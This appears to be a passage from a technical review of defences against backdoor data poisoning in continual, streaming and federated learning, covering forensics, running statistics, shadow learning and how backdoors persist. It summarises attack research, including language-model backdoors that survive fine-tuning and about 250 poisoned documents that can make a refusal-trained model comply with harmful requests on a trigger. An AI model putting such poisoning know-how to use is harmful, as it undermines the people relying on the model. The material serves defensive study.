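One experiment used a single CIFAR-100 task and a learner that kept no past samples. Without an attack, accuracy on clean test images was 78.9%. An attack that blurred the training images of all ten classes lowered it to 64.4%, and one that blurred those of only five classes lowered it to 52.2%. Accuracy on the contaminated validation set was much higher and looked reasonable. The defender also has no figure to compare that accuracy with, because nobody knows in advance what accuracy to expect on a new task.

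Contaminated validation data can make a backdoored model score higher than a clean one. Suppose 1% of the images in a task have the trigger and the target label, and the developer sets aside 500 images for validation. About five of them will be poisoned. A backdoored network gives these five the target label, which counts as correct. A network without the backdoor would probably get them wrong, so its validation accuracy would be about one percentage point lower. A developer who chooses between the two networks by validation accuracy might choose the backdoored one.

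The same problem affects defences that require a small set of clean samples. Fine-pruning, for example, removes parts of a network and then trains the rest on clean data. If the current task is poisoned, its data can't serve as the clean set, so the operator needs another source. A small hand-checked test set would be enough for some purposes, but the operator has to collect it separately and be allowed to keep it.

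Earlier tasks are harder still to check. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* that an operator who has kept no data from a task cannot measure whether the model still performs it well. They demonstrated this with a learner that used elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and was trained on five versions of the MNIST digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently. By altering the training images of the fifth task, they reduced accuracy on the first from 90% to 60%. Accuracy on the fifth task was 96%, compared with 97% without the attack, so an operator who could test only the current task would have noticed almost nothing.

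This attacker was strong, with the data for all five tasks and a copy of the model, and aimed to make the network forget a task, not to plant a backdoor. Old test data would not normally reveal a backdoor, but the operator needs it after an attempted repair to check whether removing the backdoor has damaged what the model learned earlier.

### Samples that leave too early

Defences that compare features across the whole training set work because the network has learned to use the trigger, which takes time. A defender who has stored the data can inspect it after training ends. A learner that sees each sample only once may discard the poisoned ones before their features stand out.

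Suppose 1% of the images in a stream are poisoned and spread evenly, so each window of 500 contains five. Li and colleagues found that some attacks succeed with as few as 50 poisoned images. The learner would need ten windows to see that many, and by then it would have discarded the first nine. It would probably need more, because the networks in those experiments went through the data many times. Once the features of poisoned and clean images separate, the defender can start rejecting poisoned samples as they arrive, but by then the backdoor is already in the model.

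The delay depends partly on how much of the data is poisoned. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* tested this with federated learning on handwritten characters from EMNIST. With 3% of clients malicious, the model reached 99% accuracy on ordinary images while the attack success rate (ASR) was still at most 1%, but with 25% malicious, it learned the backdoor first.

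The result for 3% seems to contradict ABL's assumption that networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. The two findings may both be correct, since Li and colleagues tested the assumption with 10% poison and on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to learn than handwritten characters. But a defender who does not know the poisoned share cannot tell in advance which pattern to expect.

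In a single pass, a rule that always isolates low-loss samples would also miss the earliest poisoned ones, which teach the network the backdoor. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" at first has a high loss, like any other mislabelled image. The loss on such images becomes low only after the network has learned the trigger.

Shadow learning, the defence proposed in the federated study, accounts for this delay. It waits until the main model's accuracy on the target label has levelled off, then uses that model's features to filter out suspicious clients and trains a second model on the updates from the rest. In a test with 15% malicious clients and changing data, a simpler version that filtered in every round did worse than one that waited. The researchers attribute this to the timing, although the two versions also differed in how long they trained each model.

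Shadow learning can wait because the clients still have their data and can take part in later rounds. In a single-pass stream, the samples may no longer be stored anywhere. Holding each sample back for longer would help, but that amounts to using a larger window.

Discarding data is less of a problem for a learner that trains on one task at a time. Pawlak and colleagues, for example, went through each CIFAR-10 task 200 times. By the end of a task, the network has had plenty of time to learn a trigger, and a defender could inspect the features before the learner discards the data.

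A defender could also compute features with a frozen extractor, a network that is not updated on the stream. Its features are available as soon as a sample arrives, but the trigger never stands out more clearly in them because the extractor does not train on the poison. Whether the defender can see the trigger depends on what the extractor learned beforehand.

### Deleting samples and retraining

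Suppose a classifier learns the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, and during the fifth task the operator discovers that the third contained a backdoor. The usual repair is to delete the poisoned images and retrain from scratch on everything else. But the operator has already discarded all the images from the first four tasks, both poisoned and clean, so retraining from scratch would produce a classifier for only two of the ten classes.

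If the operator discovers the backdoor before the third task's data is gone, they can still do most of the usual repair. They can delete the suspicious images, restore the weights from the end of the second task and train again on the rest of the third task's data. This works only if they saved those weights and the backdoor did not enter during an earlier task.

If the learner keeps a replay buffer, the operator can delete any poisoned samples they find in it, so that the learner stops training on them. The operator can also retrain on the remaining samples, but a buffer of 2,000 images is a poor substitute for the 50,000 in the full CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training set.

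In federated learning, the server has no samples to delete. It can ask the clients to train a new model, as shadow learning regularly does for its second model. But by then some clients may have left or deleted their data, and malicious clients may take part again.

### Tracing a backdoor to its source

Sometimes the first sign of a backdoor is a successful attack. The operator then has an input that contains the trigger and may want to know which training samples caused the wrong output. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for this. It starts with the attack input, the model and the complete training set, and proceeds as follows:

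1. For each training sample, calculate how the weights in the last layer would change if the network moved towards giving every class the same probability for that sample. This estimates the effect of unlearning the sample.
2. Use these values to divide the samples into two clusters.
3. Make the network unlearn one cluster. To do this, train it to give equal probabilities for the samples in that cluster while keeping the original labels for all the others.
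4. Check the attack input again. If the loss for the wrong output has not increased, the cluster was not responsible, so remove it from the list of suspects.
5. Repeat the process with the remaining suspects until no more clusters can be ruled out.

The method tests groups of samples because a backdoor usually comes from many poisoned samples, each of which contributes little. Shan and colleagues tested it on nine combinations of attacks and data sets, including clean-label attacks and malware. In every case, at least 98.4% of the samples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples. The search took 11 minutes for a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10 and over two hours for one in ImageNet. Spectral signatures did almost as well on the CIFAR-10 backdoor, but in the malware test only 2.1% of the samples they flagged were poisoned.

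This approach would suit a streaming learner well, since the operator may learn about a backdoor only months after it entered the model, but it needs data the learner has discarded. The first step examines every training sample, and the third trains on all of them. Storing the values from the first step would not be enough, because they depend on the final model and the third step still needs the samples.

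Keeping a random sample of the stream would not help much either. If 100 of 100,000 images are poisoned and the operator keeps 1% of the stream, the archive will contain one poisoned image on average. Unlearning that image would probably have little effect on the attack, so the method would rule it out as a cause.

Incomplete data could also mislead the operator. Shan and colleagues suggest that if the method cannot rule out either cluster in the first round, the operator should conclude that poisoning did not cause the error. They tested this rule with the full training set. If the operator has already discarded the poisoned samples, the method might give the same result even though poisoning caused the error.

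Even when an operator has all the data and has found the poisoned samples, identifying who supplied them requires reliable records of where each sample came from, as Shan and colleagues note. They also warn that an attacker might try to manipulate the method to frame an innocent contributor, and recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts. A streaming operator could keep such records without keeping the samples, subject to any privacy limits. The operator could then tell who contributed to a particular window, but not which of them poisoned it.

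In federated learning, forensics means identifying the client responsible for the poisoning. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, propose what they describe as the first forensic method for this setting. Identifying a client presumably requires some information about what it sent, which secure aggregation would hide from the server.

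### Where each requirement fails

If the operator keeps every sample, none of these failures follows from streaming itself. In the other four cases of data access, they occur as follows:

| Requirement | What goes wrong | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Many samples at once | Chance variation hides the poisoned group | Small windows and replay buffers; small tasks; federated rounds with few clients |
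| A poisoned minority | Group size no longer shows which samples are poisoned, and validation data may contain poison too | Single tasks and windows; federated rounds in which the attacker controls half the clients or more |
| A network that has learned the trigger | The learner discards poisoned samples before their features stand out | Mainly single-pass windows; a learner that trains repeatedly on a task can inspect it afterwards, and a federated server can wait if clients return |
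| Deletion and retraining | The poisoned samples, the clean samples or both are gone | All four cases, except for data in the current task or window; a buffer preserves a small selection, and federated clients may still have their data |
| Traceback, which also needs the full training set | The operator cannot test which samples caused the backdoor | All four cases; federated methods may still identify a client if the server has information about individual clients |

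## Can running statistics replace the discarded data?

To apply spectral signatures to a class, a defender needs the mean of the class's features and the direction in which they vary most. A learner can track both without storing samples. These statistics can cover the whole stream instead of one window, but the learner cannot recover the discarded samples from them.

### What one pass can preserve

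For each class, the learner stores a count n, a mean feature vector m and a second-moment matrix Q, which is the average of xxᵀ over all the feature vectors x seen so far. When a new sample arrives, the learner adds 1 to n and updates the other two:

m ← m + (x − m)/n

Q ← Q + (xxᵀ − Q)/n

The covariance of the class is then Σ = Q − mmᵀ. Apart from rounding errors, this is exactly what a defender would get by storing every feature vector and computing the covariance at the end. The learner can also compute these statistics separately for two windows, A and B, and combine them. With n = n_A + n_B, the result is

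Σ = (n_A Σ_A + n_B Σ_B)/n + (n_A n_B/n²)(m_A − m_B)(m_A − m_B)ᵀ

The memory needed for running statistics does not grow with the stream. With 512 features, Q has 131,328 distinct entries because it is symmetric. Storing 5,000 feature vectors would take 2.56 million numbers, about 19 times as many. The difference is proportionally smaller with more features. SPECTRE's experiments used 4,096 features, so Q would have 8.4 million distinct entries, while 5,000 vectors would take 20.5 million numbers. For a class with a few hundred samples, storing the vectors may take less memory than storing the matrix.

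In the idealised example above, with 512 features, 5% poison and a shift of 3 standard deviations, the poison began to show at about 2,800 samples of one class. Running statistics cover that many samples after six windows of 500. But by then the learner has trained on about 140 poisoned samples, which is enough for some attacks to succeed.

The operator can also subtract a sample's exact contribution from the statistics, for example when a poisoned sample turns up in a replay buffer. But subtraction creates a privacy risk, because anyone with the statistics from just before and just after a single update can calculate the added sample's feature vector. An operator who has promised to delete samples should therefore save the statistics once per window, not after every sample.

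### Scoring later samples

If the defender finds an unusually large variance in one class, they cannot tell which of the discarded samples caused it, because the statistics contain only averages. A log of each sample's score on arrival would not help much either, since the learner would have calculated those scores before the defender knew which direction to check.

The defender also cannot be sure that poison is the cause. A class in which 5% of the samples lie 3 standard deviations from the rest can have the same covariance as a clean class that varies more in that direction. A defender who had stored the samples could plot them along v, the direction of largest variance, and look for a separate group. In a stream, the defender can do this only with samples that arrive later.

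The defender can, however, use the statistics to score those later samples as spectral signatures does. How well this works depends on how accurately they know v. In the idealised example, suppose they reject every new sample that lies more than 2 standard deviations from the class mean along v:

| Samples used to estimate v | Share of the poison's shift visible along v | Later poisoned samples rejected | Later clean samples rejected |
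|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60% | 38% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 96% | 77% | 5% |

These figures assume Gaussian features. Ten times as much data doubles the share of poisoned samples the defender catches, so it is worth keeping statistics for the whole stream. But even with 50,000 samples, almost a quarter of the poisoned samples get through, and slightly more than half of the rejected samples are clean.

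### Why the features must not change

A network that trains on the stream changes how it computes features. After an update, a feature that used to respond to wheels may respond to something else. If the learner adds up feature vectors from before and after the update, the resulting mean and covariance don't accurately describe the features from either version of the network.

If the new features were the old ones multiplied by a known matrix A, the operator could convert the statistics by replacing m with Am and Q with AQAᵀ. But training usually changes a deep network's features in more complicated ways, and the operator no longer has the old samples to run through the updated network.

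One option is to restart the statistics with each version of the model, which works if each version processes enough data. A single Composer cycle, with billions of tokens, might be enough, but a learner that updates its weights after every 500 samples would again be limited to windows of 500 samples.

The other option is a frozen extractor, as in the defence by Lin and colleagues. Its features stay comparable across the whole stream, but they may not represent the trigger. An extractor trained on ordinary photographs might compute almost the same features for an image with and without a small grey square.

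A poisoned sample with a false label can stand out even if the extractor does not respond to the trigger. A truck labelled "deer" has the features of a truck, so it probably lies far from images of deer. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned image shows a deer, so the statistics will look normal if the extractor does not respond to the trigger.

This is less of a problem if the classifier uses only the frozen features, because it cannot learn to respond to a trigger that leaves them unchanged. The danger is greater when the statistics come from a frozen extractor but the learner trains its own network on the original images. That network could learn a trigger that the defender cannot see in the frozen features.

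### Streaming estimates that resist outliers

The running covariance includes the poisoned samples, which is a problem for SPECTRE. Its whitening step works much better with a robust estimate of the covariance, which it computes from stored samples.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, developed a way to compute robust estimates in a single pass. Their starting point is a method called filtering:

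1. Find a direction in which the samples vary more than clean data should.
2. Remove samples that lie far out in that direction.
3. Repeat with the remaining samples until the variance looks normal.

This usually requires the stored data, because each round starts with the samples that remain from the round before. The streaming algorithm stores the filters instead. It applies all the existing filters to each new sample and uses fresh samples to build the next one. (It reduces the weight of suspicious samples instead of removing them outright.)

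Storing the filters saves memory only if there are few of them. With d features, many filtering methods can need around d rounds, and storing a filter of d numbers for each round takes about as much memory as a covariance matrix. Diakonikolas and colleagues designed a method for estimating the mean that needs far fewer rounds, so its memory use grows roughly in proportion to d. They also used it to estimate a covariance matrix.

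In *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023), the same four researchers extended the approach to find the direction of largest variance. The table gives the guarantees from both papers, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The contaminated share of the data, ε, must be small. "Subgaussian" means roughly that extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve.

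| Estimate | Assumption about the clean data | Memory | Samples | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Variance at most 1 in every direction | d | d²/ε | √ε |
| Mean | Subgaussian, variance 1 in every direction | d | d²/ε² | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Covariance | Gaussian | d² | d⁴/ε² | ε log(1/ε), relative to the true covariance |
| Direction of largest variance | Subgaussian, mean zero | d/ε | Polynomial in d/ε | Variance along it falls short of the maximum by a share of ε log(1/ε) |

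With 512 features and 5% contamination, these formulas give 5 million to 105 million samples for the mean and about 27 trillion for the covariance. These are worst-case upper limits, and a practical method might need far fewer samples. Still, SPECTRE needs the covariance, and a class with thousands of images is far too small for that guarantee to apply.

A robust mean would not help much against a subtle backdoor. In the idealised example, the poison moves the ordinary mean by only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 standard deviations, about the same order of magnitude as the error the guarantee allows. The method is more useful against extreme outliers. If 5% of samples lay 100 standard deviations away, they would move the ordinary mean by 5 standard deviations.

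The 2023 algorithm looks for the direction in which the *clean* data varies most, while spectral signatures relies on the variance that the poison adds. The 2023 algorithm's filters might be more useful to a defender than the final direction it returns. Each filter consists of a direction v and a threshold T and rejects any sample x with |v · x| > T, so a defender could apply it to new samples too. However, Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantee only that the final direction is accurate, not that the filters will reject every poisoned sample.

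Both papers also limit the attacker in a single-pass stream. The attacker may replace the clean distribution with any other within ε of it in total variation distance, which roughly means changing a fraction ε of the data. The algorithm then draws independent samples from the altered distribution, so the attacker can choose what the poison looks like but not when it arrives.

The guarantees do not cover an attacker who sends 250 poisoned samples in one window, or who waits until the algorithm has built its filters. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a single-pass algorithm with similar memory could withstand an attacker who controls the order of the data. Its method can withstand such an attacker if it can make several passes over the data, which a streaming learner cannot do. Both papers are theoretical and deal with outliers in general, so they provide no direct evidence about backdoors.

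### Natural drift can look like poison

These guarantees also assume that the clean data always comes from the same distribution. In practice, a shop's product photographs change with the seasons, and a new camera can change every image in a stream.

In the formula for combining two windows, the last term has the same form as the variance that poison adds to a class. Suppose the mean of a clean class moves by 1.3 standard deviations halfway through the stream and then stays there. This adds a variance of

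0.5 × 0.5 × 1.3² ≈ 0.42

which is almost the same as the 0.43 from the poison in the example. If the mean moves steadily throughout the stream, it has to travel about 2.3 standard deviations to have the same effect. A defender who has only the final covariance cannot distinguish either case from poisoning.

Keeping separate statistics for different periods can help show whether extra variance comes from a change over time. If the variance is normal in each half of the stream but the means differ, something changed between the halves. If the same extra variance appears in both halves, a single change at the midpoint cannot explain it. But a burst of poison is also a change over time. Each set of statistics also covers fewer samples, which makes a small poisoned group harder to detect.

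If there are only a few contributors, the operator could keep separate statistics for each. A change of season should affect most contributors, while poison might come from only one, unless the attacker has many accounts.

The learner can also give more weight to recent samples, for example by replacing n with a constant in the update formulas. The statistics then follow natural drift, but an attacker may be able to move them too.

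### How far can slow poisoning move a detector?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move a simple detector that keeps learning. They published a revised version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2012. The detector accepts a sample x if it lies within a distance r of a centre c, and then updates the centre:

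c ← c + (x − c)/n

If n counts all the samples so far, the centre c is their running mean. If n is constant, older samples gradually lose their influence. An accepted sample is at most r away from c, so it can move c by at most r/n.

Let D be the distance that i attack samples can move the centre, measured in units of r. If the attacker supplies all the new data, the limits are

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if n starts at this value and grows with every sample

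D ≤ i/n if n is constant

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 samples in the growing case but 3,000 in the constant one. Kloft and Laskov also examined detectors that store a fixed number of samples and replace the oldest, a random one or the nearest to the new arrival. An attacker could still move the centre at a roughly constant rate.

An attacker usually controls only part of the data. Let ν be the attacker's share, and suppose that the clean samples are centred on the original position. At each step, the attack samples push the centre away by at most ν/n on average, and the clean samples pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

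D = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement never exceeds this value, no matter how long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the data and one radius for an attacker with 50%.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every clean sample, which may stop being true as the centre moves. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of clean samples that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe version and pauses the updates. The bound then becomes

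D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. The operator needs enough data to estimate the rejection rate, and the paper suggests holding incoming data for a period such as 24 hours before training on it, which a strict single-pass learner could not do.

The researchers tested their analysis on 2,950 normal web requests and attacks from 20 classes. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation, one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2% failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, so the formula was quite accurate in this case.

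The attacker in these cases wanted the detector to accept a particular malicious request and used no trigger, so the attacks were not backdoors. Other research on poisoning online learners has often had aims other than backdoors too. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that attacks designed for streaming data did significantly better than attacks that ignored the streaming, but it left online defences to future work.

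*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studied four standard defences against indiscriminate poisoning, in which the attacker tries to increase the classifier's loss. It identified when the defences resist rapid poisoning by a powerful attacker and when they allow it. For a weaker and more realistic attacker, success depended on how easy the learning problem was.

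The bound from the web-traffic study applies to a running class mean with a fixed acceptance radius, but it is less reassuring when there are many features. In the idealised example with 512 features, a clean sample typically lies about 22.6 standard deviations from the class mean, because small differences in many directions add up. The detector would need a radius of about 25 standard deviations to accept 99.9% of clean samples. An attacker with 5% of the class could then move the mean by up to 1.3 standard deviations, almost half the distance between the clean and poisoned groups.

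Such a detector would also miss most of the poisoned samples from the start, because a shift of 3 standard deviations in one direction increases the typical distance from the mean only from 22.6 to 22.8. Measuring distance only along the direction of the shift avoids this problem, but the defender first has to find that direction, which takes thousands of samples in this example.

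## Does a backdoor fade or build up as learning continues?

When a poisoned sample leaves a streaming learner's window, the update it caused stays in the weights. Whether the backdoor then fades or builds up depends largely on the attacker. Later training on clean data tends to weaken the backdoor if the attacker poisons one task and then stops, but if poisoned samples keep arriving, the few that a filter misses in each round can add up.

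### Backdoors that fade

Guo and colleagues planted three standard backdoors in an image classifier while it learned the first task of Split CIFAR-10, which divides the dataset's ten classes into five tasks of two classes each. One backdoor was BadNets, one used a trigger that varied between images, and one was a clean-label attack. The other four tasks were clean. The learner used learning without forgetting (LwF), which stores no old data but trains the model to keep giving its earlier outputs while it learns new tasks.

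The researchers drew heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. After the first task, the classifier labelled a dog with a trigger as a cat, and the heat map centred on the trigger. As the classifier learned more tasks, the heat map moved to the dog's face and the correct label returned. All three attacks failed in this way after two or three further tasks.

These examples make the fading look more complete than it was. The average attack success rate (ASR) over the five tasks was still 75% for BadNets, 74% for the varying trigger and 73% for the clean-label attack. Since ASR can't exceed 100%, BadNets must have averaged at least 37.5% over the last two tasks, which is a much weaker backdoor but still one that few operators would accept.

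Clean data does not teach a network to ignore the trigger, because the trigger never appears in it. The backdoor fades only as a side effect, when training changes weights that the backdoor relied on. Let g_clean be the gradient of the loss on clean data, and let g_backdoor be the gradient of the loss on triggered samples with the target label. A small training step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by about

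−η (g_clean · g_backdoor)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, the backdoor barely changes. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

The learning method also matters, since some methods change the weights more than others. In Guo and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the weights changed between tasks by an average of 3.93 under EWC, which penalises such changes, and 9.52 under A-GEM, which replays old samples. A backdoor might therefore last longer under EWC, but a change in weights is only indirect evidence of a change in attack success rate.

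Backdoors in language models also fade, but at very different speeds. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with a simple trigger of rare words in three small models that classified the sentiment of film reviews, then trained the models on clean reviews. The ASR fell from 46% to 0% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 87% to 4% in the one with 1 billion, but only from 100% to 70% in the one with 0.5 billion. An operator who waits for a backdoor to disappear cannot know which of these cases applies.

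### Backdoors that persist

Guo and colleagues designed their two stronger attacks to survive later tasks. The first works through the loss code, and the second through control of a single task's training. In the same Split CIFAR-10 test, their average ASRs were 92% and 90%, with little change from task to task. The researchers tried the second attack on 36 combinations of learning method, network and data set, and the lowest ASR was 82%.

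Inspecting the incoming data would not reveal either attack. The tampered code adds triggers to clean samples during training, so the incoming data contains no poison. An attacker who controls the training of a task can add their own samples and hand over only the finished weights.

The attack on a single task depends on that task's most important neurons staying stable while the model learns other tasks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) disputes this assumption for class-incremental learning, where each task adds new classes and the model must choose among all the classes seen so far. In the paper's tests, existing attacks weakened substantially as the model learned more tasks.

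But the same paper proposes an attack that kept a high ASR to the end on every benchmark. The attacker manipulates a small number of examples in the early training data. The operator therefore receives the poisoned samples, so this result is more relevant to data inspection than those of Guo and colleagues. It also means that an attacker does not necessarily need access to code or training to make a backdoor last.

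Cui and colleagues studied whether backdoors persist in language models that users download and adapt. The attacker trains the model before release and cannot control it afterwards. Users first train it on clean data for the backdoor's target task, then on mathematics and programming. The attack designed to persist kept 99% to 100% of its original ASR through both rounds in two Qwen2.5 models and one LLaMA3.2 model.

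The second-round result depends on how the users trained the model. They mixed in clean film reviews so that it would not forget how to classify them, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model then had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and a clean accuracy on reviews of 88%. Without those reviews, the ASR fell to 67% and clean accuracy was 81%. Freezing some of the weights also kept the ASR at 100%. Both techniques are meant to preserve what a model has learned, and here they also preserved the backdoor, even though the added reviews were all clean.

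These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The attacker did all the poisoning before release, so inspecting the users' own data would not have revealed it.

In *Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024) study systems that learn from several data suppliers without storing private data for long, and warn that the systems' strong memory may also retain what they learned from poisoned data. For models that learn from graphs, *BadGCL* (2026) derives an upper limit on the backdoor's loss after the attacker has left and the model has trained on further clean tasks. The limit assumes, among other things, that the poisoning changes the model's internal representations only by a bounded amount.

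### How missed samples add up

An attacker who keeps contributing data does not need a backdoor that lasts on its own. Suppose a learner receives 1,000 samples per round, 10 of them are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of the poisoned ones. On average, half a poisoned sample gets through per round, so after 1,000 rounds the model has trained on about 500. A filter that caught 99% would let through only about 100 in that time, but the total would still reach about 500 after 5,000 rounds.

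Forgetting can limit this growth. In a simple model, q poisoned samples get through in each round, and training erases a fixed share f of the effect of all earlier ones. After t rounds, the remaining effect is equivalent to

B = q (1 − (1 − f)ᵗ) / f

fresh poisoned samples. As t grows, B levels off at q/f. With q = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Share forgotten per round | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Limit |
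|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 500 | None |
| 0.1% | 48 | 316 | 500 |
| 1% | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an attack needs the equivalent of 50 fresh poisoned samples, which was enough for some attacks on CIFAR-10. The backdoor never reaches full strength if the model forgets more than 1% per round, meaning that a poisoned sample loses half its effect in fewer than 69 rounds. A model that forgot its legitimate knowledge this quickly would need to be retrained on it constantly. Continual-learning methods exist to prevent such forgetting, so using them may also raise the maximum strength the backdoor can reach.

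Real networks do not forget at a constant rate, and the effects of poisoned samples do not simply add up. The filter's 95% catch rate may also change. It may rise if the backdoor makes poisoned samples stand out more, or fall if an attacker learns what the filter rejects and finds samples it accepts. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the catch rate in a single round is a poor measure of safety over a long stream unless the operator also knows how many rounds there will be and how fast the model forgets.

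### How many poisoned samples are enough?

Evidence from language models suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, so a long stream of clean samples may not protect a model simply by lowering that share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to try to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

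The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, when each trained on the standard amount for its size. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an increase above 50 as a success, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200 at every size.

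These experiments also give some evidence about forgetting. With 250 poisoned documents, the smaller model processed about 48 million tokens, or pieces of text, between poisoned documents, and the largest processed about a billion. If each clean token erased the same share of the backdoor in both models, the largest should have been much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have made up for the additional clean data. The experiments do not separate the effect of model size from the effect of the additional clean data.

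The researchers also continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. For a given number of poisoned samples, the ASR was similar whatever the share. The attack needed more poisoned samples when many appeared in the same batch, possibly because the model has to be trained on poison in a certain number of separate updates. If this holds generally, poisoned samples that get past a filter a few at a time could do at least as much damage as the same number arriving together.

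After this backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) reached almost 100%, Souly and colleagues trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last because they had only three such mixtures to compare.

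The number 250 comes from one type of backdoor and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it should not be treated as a universal threshold. The finding that adding clean data did little to protect the model is more general. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, with a backdoor that made it comply with them. A filter that reduces poison from 1% of a stream to 0.05% may therefore only delay the attack.

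### Backdoor leakage in federated learning

The most direct measurements of this build-up come from federated learning. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2023) calls it backdoor leakage. It is the published version of *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, which proposed shadow learning.

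In the main experiment, a server trained a classifier on handwritten digits from EMNIST. It selected 50 clients in each round, each with 100 images. Each malicious client had ten images of a 7 with a black square in the corner, labeled "1". With 3% of clients malicious, an average round included 1.5 malicious clients and 15 poisoned images among 5,000.

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment for 12,000 rounds without changing the data. Some of the defences they tested were designed to exclude malicious clients, and others limited the size of each client's update or added noise. The attack success rate (ASR) eventually approached 100% against every existing defence. SPECTRE, which uses a robust covariance estimate to find outliers, took the longest to fail. Against existing defences, the ASR also rose to about 100% on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

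The length of the experiment helps explain this. Over 12,000 rounds, malicious clients contributed about 18,000 times. A filter that caught 95% of those contributions would have let about 900 through.

### Which does the model learn first?

Leakage takes time, so the server could stop training before the backdoor becomes effective, but this helps only if the model has already learned its main task. The EMNIST model learned the digits before the backdoor only with 3% malicious clients. With 25%, it learned the backdoor first, so stopping early would have left it with a backdoor and poor accuracy.

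The findings of Souly and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. If a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of poisoned samples, the attack succeeds sooner when more arrive in each round. With 3% malicious clients, the EMNIST model received about 15 poisoned images per round. With 25%, it received about 125, so it would reach the same total in less than an eighth of the time. The time needed to learn ordinary digits would change much less.

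A harder main task takes the network longer to learn, which also gives the backdoor more time to develop. Wang and colleagues attribute the slightly higher ASR of their defence on CIFAR-10 to this effect. They conclude that early stopping works only if the malicious share is small relative to the difficulty of the task.

### How shadow learning works

Shadow learning uses a filter to make the malicious share small and then stops training early. It maintains two models. The backbone model trains continuously on data from all clients, and the shadow model trains briefly on data from those who pass the filter. In the basic version, the server knows the target label and proceeds as follows:

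1. In every round, update the backbone with the contributions of all selected clients, including malicious ones. The backbone will eventually contain the backdoor.
2. Track the backbone's training accuracy on the target label. Once it changes by less than 0.05% between two rounds, treat the backbone as having learned that label.
3. Ask each client for the average of the backbone's feature vectors for its samples with the target label. Use SPECTRE to estimate the mean and covariance of the honest clients' averages and to set a threshold for outliers.
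4. Start a shadow model from random weights and train it only on updates from clients below the threshold. Keep applying the same filter in later rounds.
5. Stop training the shadow model when its accuracy on the target label levels off. To limit the influence of malicious clients, ignore the lowest accuracies that clients report.
6. If the backbone's accuracy on the target label later changes by more than 2% between rounds, assume that the data has changed. Discard the shadow model and repeat the process from step 2.

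The backbone classifies each new input first. If it predicts any label other than the target, the system accepts that label, because the backdoor only pushes predictions towards the target. If it predicts the target, the shadow model makes the final decision.

The shadow model accumulates fewer poisoned samples than the backbone because it trains for less time. In the example with half a poisoned sample per round, a shadow model that trained for 100 rounds would receive 50 poisoned samples, however long the backbone had been running. Early stopping then has to prevent the shadow model from learning the backdoor from those 50 samples.

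The backbone is useful even though it contains the backdoor. In one test, Wang and colleagues cut the number of images for four of the digits to a tenth. A shadow model alone performed poorly because it was trained on too few examples of those digits, but the backbone had learned them earlier. When 15% of clients were malicious, the two models together reached 99.7% accuracy with an attack success rate of 1.0%.

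The basic version requires a known target label. If the label is unknown, the server can train a shadow model for each possible target and keep the models whose filters most clearly separate suspicious clients from the rest. With 30% malicious clients, this kept the average attack success rate near zero when the server could rule out at least one of the ten digits as the target. The method was somewhat less reliable when the server could rule out none.

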